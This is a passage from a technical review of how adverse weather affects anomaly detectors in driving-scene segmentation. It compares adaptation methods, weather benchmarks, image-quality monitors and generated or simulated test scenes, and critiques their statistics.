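The adjustment starts with batch normalisation, a step in many of the network's layers that subtracts a mean from the layer's outputs and divides the result by a standard deviation. This keeps the values that later layers receive in the same range as in training. Normally the network uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training. Smog shifts the outputs, so the stored values no longer match them, and the error carries into later layers.

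ATTA therefore computes the image's own mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) in each of these layers. It measures how far they are from the stored values by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here two bell curves with those means and standard deviations. Adding the divergences over all layers gives a total D, which ATTA converts into a probability that the image comes from unfamiliar conditions:

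P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + a)/b))

The constants a and b depend on how much the training images vary among themselves. ATTA then mixes the image's statistics with the stored ones:

μ_mixed = P·μ(x) + (1 − P)·μ_train

σ²_mixed = P·σ²(x) + (1 − P)·σ²_train

Suppose a layer has a stored mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A smoggy image has a mean of 3.0 and a clear one a mean of 2.1, both with the same standard deviation. The divergences are 2 for the smoggy image and 0.02 for the clear one. If P is 0.9 for the smoggy image, the mixed mean is 2.9. An output of 3.0, which is average for that image, then normalises to (3.0 − 2.9)/0.5 = 0.2. With the stored values, it would normalise to 2.0, which would make it look unusual. If P is 0.1 for the clear image, the mean moves only from 2.0 to 2.01.

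After this correction, ATTA trains the network briefly on its own output. It fits two bell curves to the anomaly scores of the image's pixels, one for a low-scoring group that it takes to be normal and one for a high-scoring group that it takes to be anomalous. Let c be the score at which the two curves cross, each weighted by the size of its group, and let s be the standard deviation of all the scores. A pixel with score G then has this probability of being an anomaly:

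p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G − c)/s))

ATTA labels pixels below 0.3 as normal and those above 0.6 as anomalous, and ignores the rest. With c = −5 and s = 2, for example, a score of −8 gives 0.18 (normal), −5.5 gives 0.44 (ignored) and −3 gives 0.73 (anomalous). It then takes one training step to make the network more confident in these labels, giving anomalous pixels extra weight because there are few of them. The step changes only the final classification block, and ATTA restores the network to its original state before the next image.

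One weakness of ATTA is that it tries to fit a high-scoring group even when the road is empty. Benchmarks built around anomalies cannot measure how often this would cause errors on an ordinary drive.

On the altered images, ATTA reduced PEBAL's FPR95 from 97.17 to 2.94 and raised its AP from 57.02 to 87.14. The average FPR95 across all six detectors fell to 16.5, nearly the same as the 16.4 on the original images.

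The recovery suggests that the smog left evidence of most of the objects in the image, and that the errors arose because the network's stored statistics no longer fitted. Transductive batch normalisation (TBN), a simpler method, supports this explanation, since it reduced PEBAL's FPR95 to 4.26 merely by replacing the stored statistics with those of the test image. Natural fog may be harder to correct this way, because one adjustment for the whole image cannot suit both a clear foreground and a hidden background.

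Gao, Yan and He chose ATTA's settings using these same altered images, which may exaggerate how much performance ATTA recovers but doesn't affect how far the unadapted detectors' performance collapsed. ATTA's gains varied on real photographs. It reduced PEBAL's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly only from 44.6 to 33.6, but it raised AP from 5.0 to 76.5 on RoadObstacle21, where lighting and weather also vary.

### Why adapting to every image can backfire

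TBN improves anomaly detection in smog but worsens it when conditions are close to those in training. Tent, a widely used method that combines TBN with a training step to make the network's predictions more confident, has the same effects. The table gives PEBAL's FPR95 with each method. Fishyscapes LostAndFound consists of real photographs taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so its conditions are nearly the same as in training.

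| Method | Static, original | Static, altered | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL alone | 1.52 | 97.17 | 4.76 |
| With TBN | 2.33 | 4.26 | 29.37 |
| With Tent | 4.09 | 4.43 | 29.54 |
| With ATTA | 1.15 | 2.94 | 4.48 |

On LostAndFound, TBN raised the false positive rate sixfold and cut AP from 58.8 to 35.0. A single image gives a poor estimate of what is normal. A lorry that fills half the frame changes the layer's mean even if the weather stays the same, and correcting for that change distorts the rest of the image. ATTA mostly avoids this because P stays low for familiar conditions.

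In principle, Tent's training step also lowers the anomaly score of an object such as a cow, because it makes the network more confident everywhere. On LostAndFound, however, Tent did only slightly worse than TBN, so most of the harm there came from the batch statistics that both methods use.

Carrying the adjustments over from one image to the next did not help either. On RoadAnomaly, this raised ATTA's FPR95 from 34 to 51 or 68, depending on the order of the images. RoadAnomaly's photographs are unrelated, though, so consecutive frames from a car might give a better result. ATTA took 2.7 seconds per image on an older graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for the network alone.

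Test-time adaptation is still immature outside image classification. The review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes it as barely explored for object detection and lists collapse when adapting to one or a few images as an open problem. The later joint training by Gao and colleagues avoids the extra computation while driving by training the network on changed weather beforehand.

### Newer networks in edited weather

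The main ATTA test used DeepLabv3+, an older convolutional network with batch normalisation. Many newer networks are transformers with layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image instead of using stored ones that don't fit smoggy images. The same collapse may therefore not occur in these networks.

A test on newer detectors found smaller effects. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, added fog to the LostAndFound photographs using the Foggy Cityscapes method, which accounts for distance. They tested U3HS, a convolutional network, and Prior2Former, a transformer, neither of which had been trained on foreign objects. The last column gives the AUROC of a separate monitor for distinguishing foggy images from clear ones.

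| Visibility | U3HS: AP | FPR95 | Prior2Former: AP | FPR95 | Fog monitor: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 | – |
| 600 m | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 | 60.5 |
| 300 m | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 | 70.3 |
| 150 m | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 88.2 |

Even the lightest fog raised U3HS's false positive rate by nearly 20 points, and thicker fog did not raise it further. Prior2Former's results barely changed, and its AP rose slightly. But visibility of 150 m is still fairly good, and these numbers exclude false alarms outside the road region. Two networks are also too few to show that transformers in general handle fog better.

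Edited images with known classes support the comparison between network types. In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) used a generative image editor to change 500 Cityscapes images according to text instructions and kept the original labels. They tested three convolutional networks and three transformers, all trained on ordinary Cityscapes. The table shows the average loss in mIoU points for each group.

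| Edited condition | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Fog | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Rain | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| Dawn | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| Autumn | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| Night | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Sunshine | 28.4 | 18.0 |
| Snow | 52.1 | 21.8 |

DeepLabv3+ lost the most of the six, 28.4 points on average and 57.3 in snow, so tests on this network may exaggerate how much weather affects current detectors. However, *U-SEG* (2026) found that DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, did not consistently beat older backbones on tests of segmentation uncertainty. DINOv2 also lagged in segmentation on Cityscapes, which the paper attributes to the dataset's lack of variety.

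Snow was also among the most damaging alterations, and motion blur among the least, in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2024), which tested networks that turn camera images into overhead maps.

The ranking of conditions in Cityscape-Adverse calls for some caution, because sunshine reduced accuracy more than rain or fog did. This suggests that the size of the loss depends partly on how strongly the image editor changed the picture. Suryanto and colleagues checked the test images by hand and rejected between 0% and 7% of them, depending on the condition. In some rejected images, a person had partly dissolved into mist or a road had become a flower garden. Such errors would be a greater problem in an anomaly benchmark, where the editor could erase the obstacle under test or add an unlabelled one.

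### Monitoring the whole image

A vehicle could instead respond to the bad conditions themselves, by slowing down or handing control to a human driver. It would then need a monitor that gives each image a single score. Averaging the anomaly detector's pixel scores doesn't work well. When Schmidt and colleagues did this with U3HS, the AUROC for telling ACDC's bad-weather images from Cityscapes' clear ones was only 29.5, which means the bad-weather images tended to have lower average scores.

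*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* uses a separate network for this purpose. A vision foundation model, trained on large and varied image collections, converts each image into a list of features. A second model learns how common these features are in the driving software's training images, and the monitor rejects an image whose features are improbable. The best combination used the image encoder of Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description. The table shows how many altered or bad-weather images this combination wrongly accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images.

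| Condition | Images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Lightest artificial fog | 36% |
| Densest artificial fog | 0% |
| Artificial drops on the lens | 0% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% |
| Real fog | 8% |
| Real night | 2% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) added the artificial drops and flares to Cityscapes images. The monitoring study attributes the weaker result in real rain to ACDC showing rain in the scene and not on the lens. That explanation is doubtful, because Tijink and colleagues found that drops on the lens are frequent in ACDC.

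For the real conditions, the study included clear-weather ACDC images in the monitor's training data. Without this step, a monitor can appear to detect weather when it is detecting a different camera or city. Schmidt and colleagues trained their monitor only on Cityscapes, and it separated ACDC's bad-weather images with an AUROC of 99.9. But it did equally well on A2D2, another German driving dataset, which they had included as a minor change of surroundings. On Foggy Cityscapes, where the camera and streets stay the same, AUROC was 84.5. Artificial rain on Cityscapes still gave 99.1, however, so the change of camera doesn't fully explain the high scores.

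In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, the monitor was not much better than chance at detecting light fog (AUROC 60.5 at 600 m visibility), yet that fog had already raised U3HS's false positive rate on anomalies from 26.1 to 45.4. They argue that missing light fog matters little, because it harms segmentation of known classes much less than dense fog does. But a vehicle relying on that monitor would often carry on as normal with a much less reliable anomaly detector.

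With the same threshold, Grounding DINO's monitor also rejected 84% of LostAndFound images, so a rejection could mean fog or fallen cargo.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to make a monitor respond only to image quality. They trained it to produce similar features for different scenes with the same artificial damage, and to separate scenes with different damage. Its score is the distance between an image's features and the average features of clean images. They propose choosing the threshold on clean images and then keeping it fixed, as a vehicle would have to do, though a new camera may require a new threshold.

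On artificially damaged everyday photographs, AUROC ranged from 89 for the mildest damage to 97 for the most severe. It was lower for real weather in Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of real drives, at 69 for heavy snow, 77 for dense fog and 79 for heavy rain. Adding artificial weather to the training raised these scores to 72, 82 and 87. Snow was also difficult in *DRIVE-C* (2026), a driving dataset with 12 types of artificial damage. Its baseline model tracked the severity of underexposure fairly well (correlation 0.77) but that of snow poorly (0.29).

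Even an accurate monitor doesn't show whether the driving software will fail on a particular image. The foundation-model study tested rejection by running Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on images from Indian roads. Rejecting the least familiar quarter of the images raised a ResNet-50 network's mIoU from 43.6 to 44.7, and rejecting three quarters raised it to 49.4. At the higher rejection rate, a vehicle that slowed down or handed over control at every rejection would do so for most of the images, and its segmentation of the rest would still be poor.

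## Real photographs sorted by weather

Edited images keep the objects the same but only imitate the weather. Photographs taken in real storms show genuine weather, but each tends to show a different object on a different road. Xia and colleagues published the main anomaly benchmark of this kind, ComsAmy, in April 2025. It contains 468 photographs from the web and covers seven weather conditions (clear, night, frost, fog, rain, blizzard and sandstorm), seven road settings and 48 types of anomaly. The collection is small, but RoadAnomaly has only 60 images and the larger test set in SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327.

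### Clear and adverse results

Xia and colleagues sorted the photographs by hand into 250 taken in clear weather and 218 in adverse conditions, then scored each detector on each group. The table gives the results in percent for four detectors.

| Detector | AP: clear | adverse | change | FPR95: clear | adverse | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.85 | 19.28 | −13.6 | 68.32 | 83.06 | +14.7 |
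| PEBAL | 40.38 | 21.33 | −19.1 | 55.41 | 84.16 | +28.8 |
| RPL | 65.42 | 49.67 | −15.8 | 43.60 | 61.42 | +17.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 68.87 | 47.30 | −21.6 | 59.67 | 62.03 | +2.4 |

All four methods did worse by both measures on the photographs taken in adverse weather. PEBAL's false alarms rose most. To detect 95% of the anomaly pixels in these photographs, it would also have to flag 84% of the other pixels, which is too many for a vehicle to use.

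Two other detectors changed less. DenseHybrid, from 2022, had an FPR95 of about 95 even in clear weather, so bad weather could hardly make it worse. Meta-OoD's AP and FPR95 scores all lie between 49 and 59, so neither measure changed by more than ten points. This is surprising, because its FPR95 rose from 14 to 100 on the altered Fishyscapes images. Detectors that deteriorate sharply in artificial smog evidently don't always do so in real bad weather, although Meta-OoD's FPR95 on ComsAmy was already much higher in clear weather.

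This comparison uses a reduced version of RPL that lacks the training on COCO objects in their original surroundings. On RoadAnomaly, the full version has an AP of 71.6 and an FPR95 of 17.7, compared with 66.7 and 25.7 for the reduced one. The ComsAmy figures therefore probably understate how well RPL can perform in unfamiliar places.

ComsAmy's photographs are hard even in clear weather. Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 is 13.5 on RoadAnomaly and 59.7 on the clear half of ComsAmy, an increase of 46 points. It rises only another 2.4 points on the adverse half. For the reduced RPL, both increases are about 18 points. Something other than weather, perhaps the road settings or the kinds of object, must account for a large part of ComsAmy's difficulty.

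### Which conditions did the most harm

Xia and colleagues also scored RPL and Mask2Anomaly in each adverse condition and averaged the two detectors' results. Performance fell most in sandstorms, blizzards and rain, which markedly lowered AP and raised FPR95. The detectors performed better at night and in frost and fog. Xia and colleagues suggest that conditions such as blizzards severely disrupt visual information, and that the detectors had not been trained for this.

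Most of this ranking is physically plausible. A sandstorm, unlike fog, changes the colour of the whole scene, and rain covers the road with reflections. Frost may leave the shape and markings of a road visible. The mild effect of fog is harder to interpret because the ranking does not include visibility figures.

Suryanto and colleagues measured accuracy on known classes in edited street scenes and found a partly similar order. Snow reduced accuracy the most there too, and rain reduced it more than fog. But night reduced it more than rain, the reverse of ComsAmy's order. A night photograph can show a well-lit avenue or a country lane beyond the reach of the headlamps, so night can rank differently in two collections without either result being wrong.

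### DiffEEL

Xia and colleagues propose DiffEEL, a remedy that can be added to an existing detector. It changes the anomaly score, the training loss and the foreign objects used in training.

Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, made 25,051 of the 44,500 objects in the full training set, and the rest come from COCO. A typical prompt describes one dog in the wild. A second program cuts the dog out of its background, and a third finds a suitable place for it in a Cityscapes photograph, then adjusts its size and lighting to match. This avoids the mismatched lighting of plain pasting.

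The new score adds entropy to energy:

S = α·H − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here H is the entropy, α is a weight set to 1, and the second term, including its minus sign, is the energy. Energy alone gives a high anomaly score to any pixel with weak logits, including pixels of ordinary things that are hard to classify. Xia and colleagues observed that many such background pixels still have low entropy, because the network gives one class a much higher probability than the others. Adding entropy therefore raises the scores of pixels whose class is unclear relative to those of difficult but recognised background.

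The three-class network from earlier shows the effect. The logits are invented.

| Pixel | Logits | Energy | Entropy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt in clear weather | 12, 4, 3 | −12.0 | 0.004 | −12.0 |
| Asphalt in fog, still recognised | 6, −2, −3 | −6.0 | 0.004 | −6.0 |
| Unknown object, class unclear | 5.3, 4.8, 4.3 | −6.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 |

The combined score can separate the foggy asphalt from the unknown object, which energy alone cannot. It fails if the network confidently mistakes the object for a known class, as it did with the cow whose logits were 6, −2 and −3. It also fails if the weather makes the road ambiguous. Deep snow could make asphalt look equally like road, sidewalk and terrain, which would raise its entropy as if it were an unknown object. With 19 classes, entropy is at most about 2.9, so it can reorder only pixels with fairly close energies.

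The new loss converts the energy into an anomaly probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−energy)), and penalises wrong probabilities. RPL's original loss changes linearly with the energy, so easy and difficult pixels have equal influence. Under the new loss, a normal pixel with an energy of −12 has almost no influence because its anomaly probability is close to zero, while a normal pixel with an energy of 3 has an anomaly probability of 95% and a strong influence. The loss also rewards high entropy on the added objects.

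Xia and colleagues added these changes to the reduced RPL one at a time. All four versions used the same number of foreign objects.

| Version | ComsAmy: AP | FPR95 | RoadAnomaly: AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes LostAndFound: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RPL | 59.43 | 50.73 | 67.66 | 25.73 | 66.73 | 3.66 |
| With generated objects | 63.87 | 42.99 | 67.67 | 24.84 | 70.99 | 1.67 |
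| And the combined score | 66.01 | 39.79 | 68.32 | 21.24 | 75.54 | 1.56 |
| And the new loss | 66.12 | 38.76 | 74.22 | 16.74 | 77.87 | 1.12 |

On ComsAmy, most of the improvement came from the generated objects and almost none from the new loss, while on RoadAnomaly it was the other way round. The paper credits the generated objects with an overall gain of 6.1 AP points, but the gain averaged over these three benchmarks is 2.9.

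The number of objects also mattered. The complete method had an FPR95 of 48.81 on ComsAmy with a quarter of the objects, hardly better than the original RPL's 50.73, and 42.48 with half of them. More varied objects therefore helped considerably on a benchmark meant to test weather, which again suggests that much of ComsAmy's difficulty comes from unfamiliar objects.

DiffEEL did not close the gap between clear and adverse photographs:

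| Detector with DiffEEL | AP: clear | adverse | change | FPR95: clear | adverse | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 72.49 | 54.70 | −17.8 | 32.86 | 47.32 | +14.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 72.85 | 52.34 | −20.5 | 31.52 | 54.09 | +22.6 |

RPL with DiffEEL still does worse in bad weather than the original RPL does in clear weather. For Mask2Anomaly, DiffEEL widened the FPR95 gap between clear and adverse weather from about 2 points to 23, because it removed many more false alarms from the clear photographs than from the adverse ones. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a noticeable gap remains. It probably remains because every training background is still a fair-weather Cityscapes street, whereas the joint training by Gao and colleagues also generates new weather.

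### Does weather explain the gap?

Xia and colleagues take the difference between the two groups as evidence that weather has a substantial impact. But the groups also contain different objects, at different distances and in different places, and any of these differences could affect the scores.

Object size is the easiest to check, because AP depends on the share of anomaly pixels and FPR95 does not. The table compares RPL with an imaginary detector whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for normal pixels and one for anomalies. The curves' means start 1.81 standard deviations apart, which gives the detector the same FPR95 as RPL on the clear photographs. The table then shows the detector's results when the anomalies become smaller and when the curves move closer together. The shares of anomaly pixels are assumptions, not measurements from ComsAmy.

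| Case | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector, anomalies cover 13% of pixels | 65 | 44 |
| Same detector, anomalies cover 6% | 49 | 44 |
| Curves 1.36 standard deviations apart, anomalies cover 13% | 48 | 61 |
| RPL, clear photographs | 65 | 44 |
| RPL, adverse photographs | 50 | 61 |

Halving the size of the objects would reproduce RPL's entire loss of AP without any change in the detector, but not the rise in FPR95. Moving the score curves for anomalous and ordinary pixels closer together reproduces both, so RPL probably separated anomalies from ordinary pixels less well in the adverse photographs.

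Mask2Anomaly's original results look more like the second row, with a large fall in AP and almost no change in FPR95. Smaller objects could cause that pattern, but so could the way the detector works. If it misses a few objects completely, their pixels get anomaly scores as low as the road's, and FPR95 is high whatever the weather. AP would then better reflect how well the detector finds the remaining objects. AP and FPR95 aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the share of anomaly pixels in each group would help.

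Even if the loss of separation is real, the weather may not be the cause. Sandstorms occur mostly in dry regions and blizzards in cold ones, so the sandstorm photographs probably show many desert roads and the blizzard photographs many polar roads. Both settings would fall outside the training data of a detector trained on German streets in sunny weather.

Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, a detector wrongly flags 30% of normal pixels in cities and 80% in deserts, regardless of the weather. If 90% of the clear-weather photographs show cities and the rest show deserts, the false positive rate for that group is 35%. If the adverse-weather photographs are split evenly between cities and deserts, the rate for that group is 55%. Bad weather would appear to add 20 percentage points, although it has no effect in this example.

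A fairer comparison would set sandstorms in deserts against clear days in deserts, and rain in cities against clear days in cities. Xia and colleagues break their results down by weather but not by road setting, so their figures can't be used for this comparison. The jump in FPR95 between RoadAnomaly and ComsAmy's clear photographs shows that a change of places and objects alone can move the score as much as the supposed effect of weather, or more.

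Another bias works in the opposite direction, because the benchmark includes only obstacles that someone saw well enough to photograph and an annotator could outline. It will not include a cow that fog hides completely at 80 metres, though it may include one visible through the fog at 10 metres. ComsAmy may therefore underestimate how many objects a detector misses in fog and darkness, the conditions that appear mild in its ranking.

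### How firm the ranking is

The six adverse conditions have 218 photographs in total, or about 36 each if the split is even. Xia and colleagues report no error bars. Averaging the scores of RPL and Mask2Anomaly does not remove the uncertainty from such small samples, because both detectors processed the same photographs. An unusually difficult set of sandstorm pictures would lower both scores.

FPR95 is especially unstable with so few images. In a group of 36 photographs, each with one object of the same size, 5% of the anomaly pixels is less than two objects. If the detector gives two objects scores typical of ordinary road, the threshold must drop to that level to catch 95% of the pixels, and FPR95 may rise above 50 however well the detector found the other 34.

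Two equally hard conditions could have very different FPR95 values just because of which photographs were available. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of missing any object, whatever the condition. In a group of 36 objects, it has about a one in six chance of missing none and about a one in ten chance of missing four or more. Unequal object sizes add to this variation, since one animal close to the camera can cover as many pixels as a hundred distant boxes.

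The problem grows when the photographs are divided further. Seven kinds of weather and seven road settings make 49 combinations. The 42 with adverse weather have about five photographs each on average, and many must have almost none, because some pairings, such as a blizzard in a desert, are rare. Six adverse conditions and 48 types of anomaly make 288 combinations, more than the number of adverse photographs. Most types of object can't appear in every condition, so a condition's score depends partly on which objects appeared in it.

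*ClimaOoD* (2025), which found smaller effects of weather in its own generated scenes, credits ComsAmy with broader coverage of scenes and weather but argues that 468 images are too few for robust evaluation. The number of images each group needs depends on the size of the difference to be detected. With 250 clear and 218 adverse photographs, a consistent fall in performance across several detectors is worth taking seriously, whatever its cause. The ranking of the six conditions is much less certain. It is reasonable to conclude from it that sandstorms, blizzards and rain deserve more testing, but not that fog and night deserve less.

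Other researchers could reduce the uncertainty by running more detectors on ComsAmy and publishing results for each photograph, but recent work still relies heavily on the older benchmarks. Yan and Elger illustrate their comparison with images from Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly. *SAFe* (2026), which also trains its detector on Cityscapes, uses SegmentMeIfYouCan and OoDIS, a benchmark that labels each anomalous object separately in images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes. Xia and colleagues report ComsAmy results only for Mask2Anomaly and its DiffEEL version, so their results don't show whether stronger detectors such as PixOOD and LARAD have the same trouble with sandstorms and blizzards.

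## Generated and simulated scenes

Researchers choose what appears in an artificial scene, so they can, at least in principle, change the weather while keeping the objects and places the same, which they cannot do with collections of photographs. They can generate a whole scene, paint an object into a real photograph of bad weather, or drive a virtual car through a simulator. These methods have given very different results so far. Bad weather lowers a detector's AP by 1 or 2 points in generated scenes, but moving from Cityscapes to real bad-weather photographs with painted-in objects lowers it by more than 20.

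### Scenes generated from a label map

*ClimaOoD* generates both the weather and the object. Its pipeline starts from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving footage annotated with weather, scene type and time of day. These annotations and an automatic caption form a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, guided by ControlNet, then generates a new image from the prompt and a label map. Changing "clear" to "snowy" in the prompt should therefore change the weather but keep the road layout the same.

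A detection network then predicts where an unknown object should go. It is trained on 64 boxes sampled from the drivable area of each label map, with boxes nearer the car made larger. Box size depends only on position, so a dog and a horse could get boxes of the same height. A diffusion model fills each predicted box with an object named in a prompt, such as a dog or a sofa, and also receives a description of the scene, such as "Tunnel, Rainy, Daytime". Finally, a segmentation program that finds objects from text outlines the new object to produce the map of true anomaly pixels.

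The pipeline produced 10,230 training images with 93 types of object. The researchers chose 1,200 of these by hand as a test set, covering six weather conditions (clear, cloudy, rain, fog, snow and night) and six road settings. An even split would put about 33 images in each of the 36 combinations. Because the test images come from the training images, a detector trained on the full set would be tested on images it was trained on. The benchmark avoids this problem by testing detectors as their developers released them.

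The table gives the results in percent for RPL and UNO, a 2024 detector that combines uncertainty about the known classes with an explicit outlier class. The last row is the plain average of the six settings.

| Road setting | RPL AP: clear | adverse | RPL FPR95: clear | adverse | UNO AP: clear | adverse | UNO FPR95: clear | adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 87.2 | 86.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
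| Highway | 82.8 | 81.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Gas station | 80.5 | 79.0 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Residential | 79.5 | 78.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 80.2 | 79.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| City street | 74.0 | 72.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Tunnel | 69.5 | 68.0 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| Average | 78.9 | 77.5 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

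Adverse weather lowered RPL's AP by only 1 to 2 points within a setting, while its AP in clear weather ranged from 69.5 in tunnels to 87.2 in parking lots. Object size could explain part of that AP range, but not the FPR95 range of 2.4 to 11.0. The two measures also rank the settings differently. Gas stations have a slightly higher AP than residential streets but more than four times the FPR95, perhaps because the detector completely missed a few objects there.

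RbA and Mask2Anomaly lost similarly little. Averaged over all four detectors and six settings, AP fell from 67.1 to 65.6 and FPR95 rose from 14.5 to 15.4. The introduction to *ClimaOoD* gives a much larger rise in average FPR95 of 3.2 points, from 7.8% to 11.0%. This cannot be an average of the published results, because no detector's FPR95 rose by more than 2 points in any setting. The paper also mentions AP losses of 3 to 5 points in tunnels and at night, but its results table shows losses of 1 to 2 points in tunnels and has no separate row for night.

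The losses are also surprisingly uniform. AP fell by 0.7 to 2.0 points in all 24 combinations of detector and setting. With about 33 clear images per setting, chance differences between the clear and adverse images should move AP by several points in either direction, unless both groups show the same scenes and objects, which the paper does not report.

It also combines all conditions other than clear into one adverse group, which presumably includes cloudy scenes, even though an overcast sky hides very little. Even if cloudy images made up a fifth of the group and showed no loss, the average loss in the other four conditions would be only about 1.8 points.

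The same pipeline can supply training images. *ClimaOoD* compares three training sets of equal size: the usual images with pasted or painted objects, generated city streets in clear weather, and generated scenes in all weathers and settings. The table shows results on RoadAnomaly21.

| Training images | RbA: AP | FPR95 | RPL: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual objects | 89.4 | 8.4 | 88.5 | 7.2 |
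| Generated, clear city streets only | 90.2 | 8.0 | 89.8 | 6.9 |
| Generated, all weathers and settings | 91.3 | 7.4 | 91.1 | 6.0 |

Roughly half of the gain came from generating clear city scenes, and the rest from adding weather and settings. The researchers added weather and settings together, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped. It also doesn't show that the detectors improved in bad weather, because it used RoadAnomaly21, which the paper lists as a clear-weather benchmark. On RoadObstacle21, which includes frost and night, the full set raised RPL's AP from 96.7 to 97.5 but lowered RbA's from 98.4 to 98.0. Both scores started high, which left little room for improvement. The full set raised AP by an average of 2.9 points across four detectors and four benchmarks, slightly less than the 3.25 the paper reports.

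### Objects painted into real weather

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the real photograph and generates only the object. Its method, POC, picks a random patch of road and uses Stable Diffusion to paint an object into it. A segmentation program then outlines the object, and POC discards the image if the program cannot find it. POC then restores the original pixels everywhere except the object and a soft border around it. This keeps some shadows and reflections but undoes accidental changes to features such as lane markings. The generator also adapts the object's lighting to the scene, most noticeably in night photographs.

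POC painted the same 25 kinds of object, including sheep, mattresses and cement mixers, into three datasets: Cityscapes, IDD (Indian roads) and ACDC (real bad weather). It also painted in known objects, such as cars and pedestrians, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising painted pixels. The table gives the results in percent for different training objects. "Painted" means that POC painted objects of the COCO types into the Cityscapes training images, in place of the usual pasted cut-outs.

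| Detector | Training objects | Cityscapes: AP | FPR95 | IDD: AP | FPR95 | ACDC: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | None | 35.4 | 13.1 | 42.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 26.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted | 93.9 | 0.5 | 85.5 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 6.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Painted | 94.7 | 0.4 | 89.1 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 8.4 |
| RPL | None | 13.8 | 44.9 | 3.5 | 61.4 | 1.3 | 79.0 |
| RPL | Pasted | 88.4 | 0.7 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 65.4 | 2.6 |
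| RPL | Painted | 94.3 | 0.4 | 90.0 | 0.7 | 81.2 | 1.3 |

With pasted training objects, Mask2Anomaly's AP was 21 points lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes, and RPL's was 23 points lower. De Jorge and colleagues attribute the drop to the change in surroundings, since the kinds of object are the same. But ACDC differs from Cityscapes in camera and streets as well as in weather and darkness. On IDD, AP was 8 to 10 points lower than on Cityscapes, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of a different camera and different streets. That would leave about 13 points for weather and darkness, although the change from German to Indian roads may be larger or smaller than the change to ACDC's roads.

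Painted objects had high anomaly scores in every dataset, but ordinary pixels also scored higher in ACDC. In one example, the night sky scored particularly high. The detectors therefore failed mainly by raising false alarms on familiar things that looked strange, rather than by missing the painted objects.

De Jorge and colleagues do not split their results by weather. Their results also depend on which objects the generator adds and where. Gao and colleagues measured an AP of 77.8 for RPL on a 200-image version of ACDC-POC, compared with 65.4 in De Jorge and colleagues' results. That 12-point difference is larger than the gap between many competing detectors, so comparing results requires one fixed set of images.

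From the same experiments, de Jorge and colleagues conclude that anomaly tests should avoid unfamiliar surroundings. They argue that vehicles will operate in areas well represented in their training data, and that testing elsewhere underestimates how well the detector finds objects. The argument is reasonable for places, because an operator can keep its cars in the cities it has mapped, but weaker for weather, because those cities also get fog and snow. Leaving unfamiliar weather out of a test would suit only a detector trained on the weather it will meet, and detectors trained on Cityscapes are not.

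Painting more realistic objects into the training images raised RPL's AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound from 58.4 to 69.2. On RoadAnomaly21, which has more varied scenes, it lowered AP from 78.3 to 68.0 and raised FPR95 from 18.1 to 46.8, probably because the training backgrounds were still Cityscapes streets.

### Drives in a simulator

A simulator can repeat the same drive past the same object in any weather it can render. It also labels objects correctly when fog hides them completely, whereas photograph collections leave such objects out and POC discards the images. None of the three main simulated datasets makes full use of these abilities.

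| Dataset | Images | Unusual objects | Conditions | Role of the objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID | 21,403 | 45 | 7 weathers at 6 times of day | Obstacle is a trained class |
| MUAD | 4,641 | 9 classes | Two levels of adverse conditions | Unknown in testing |
| AnoVox | 245,600 | 178 | Clear, cloudy, wet or rainy, at noon or sunset | Unknown in testing |

*AVOID* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with 42 combinations of weather and daylight, from clear mornings to heavy rain at night. It sets the fog density to zero and includes no snow, so most of the combinations are different mixtures of light, cloud and water.

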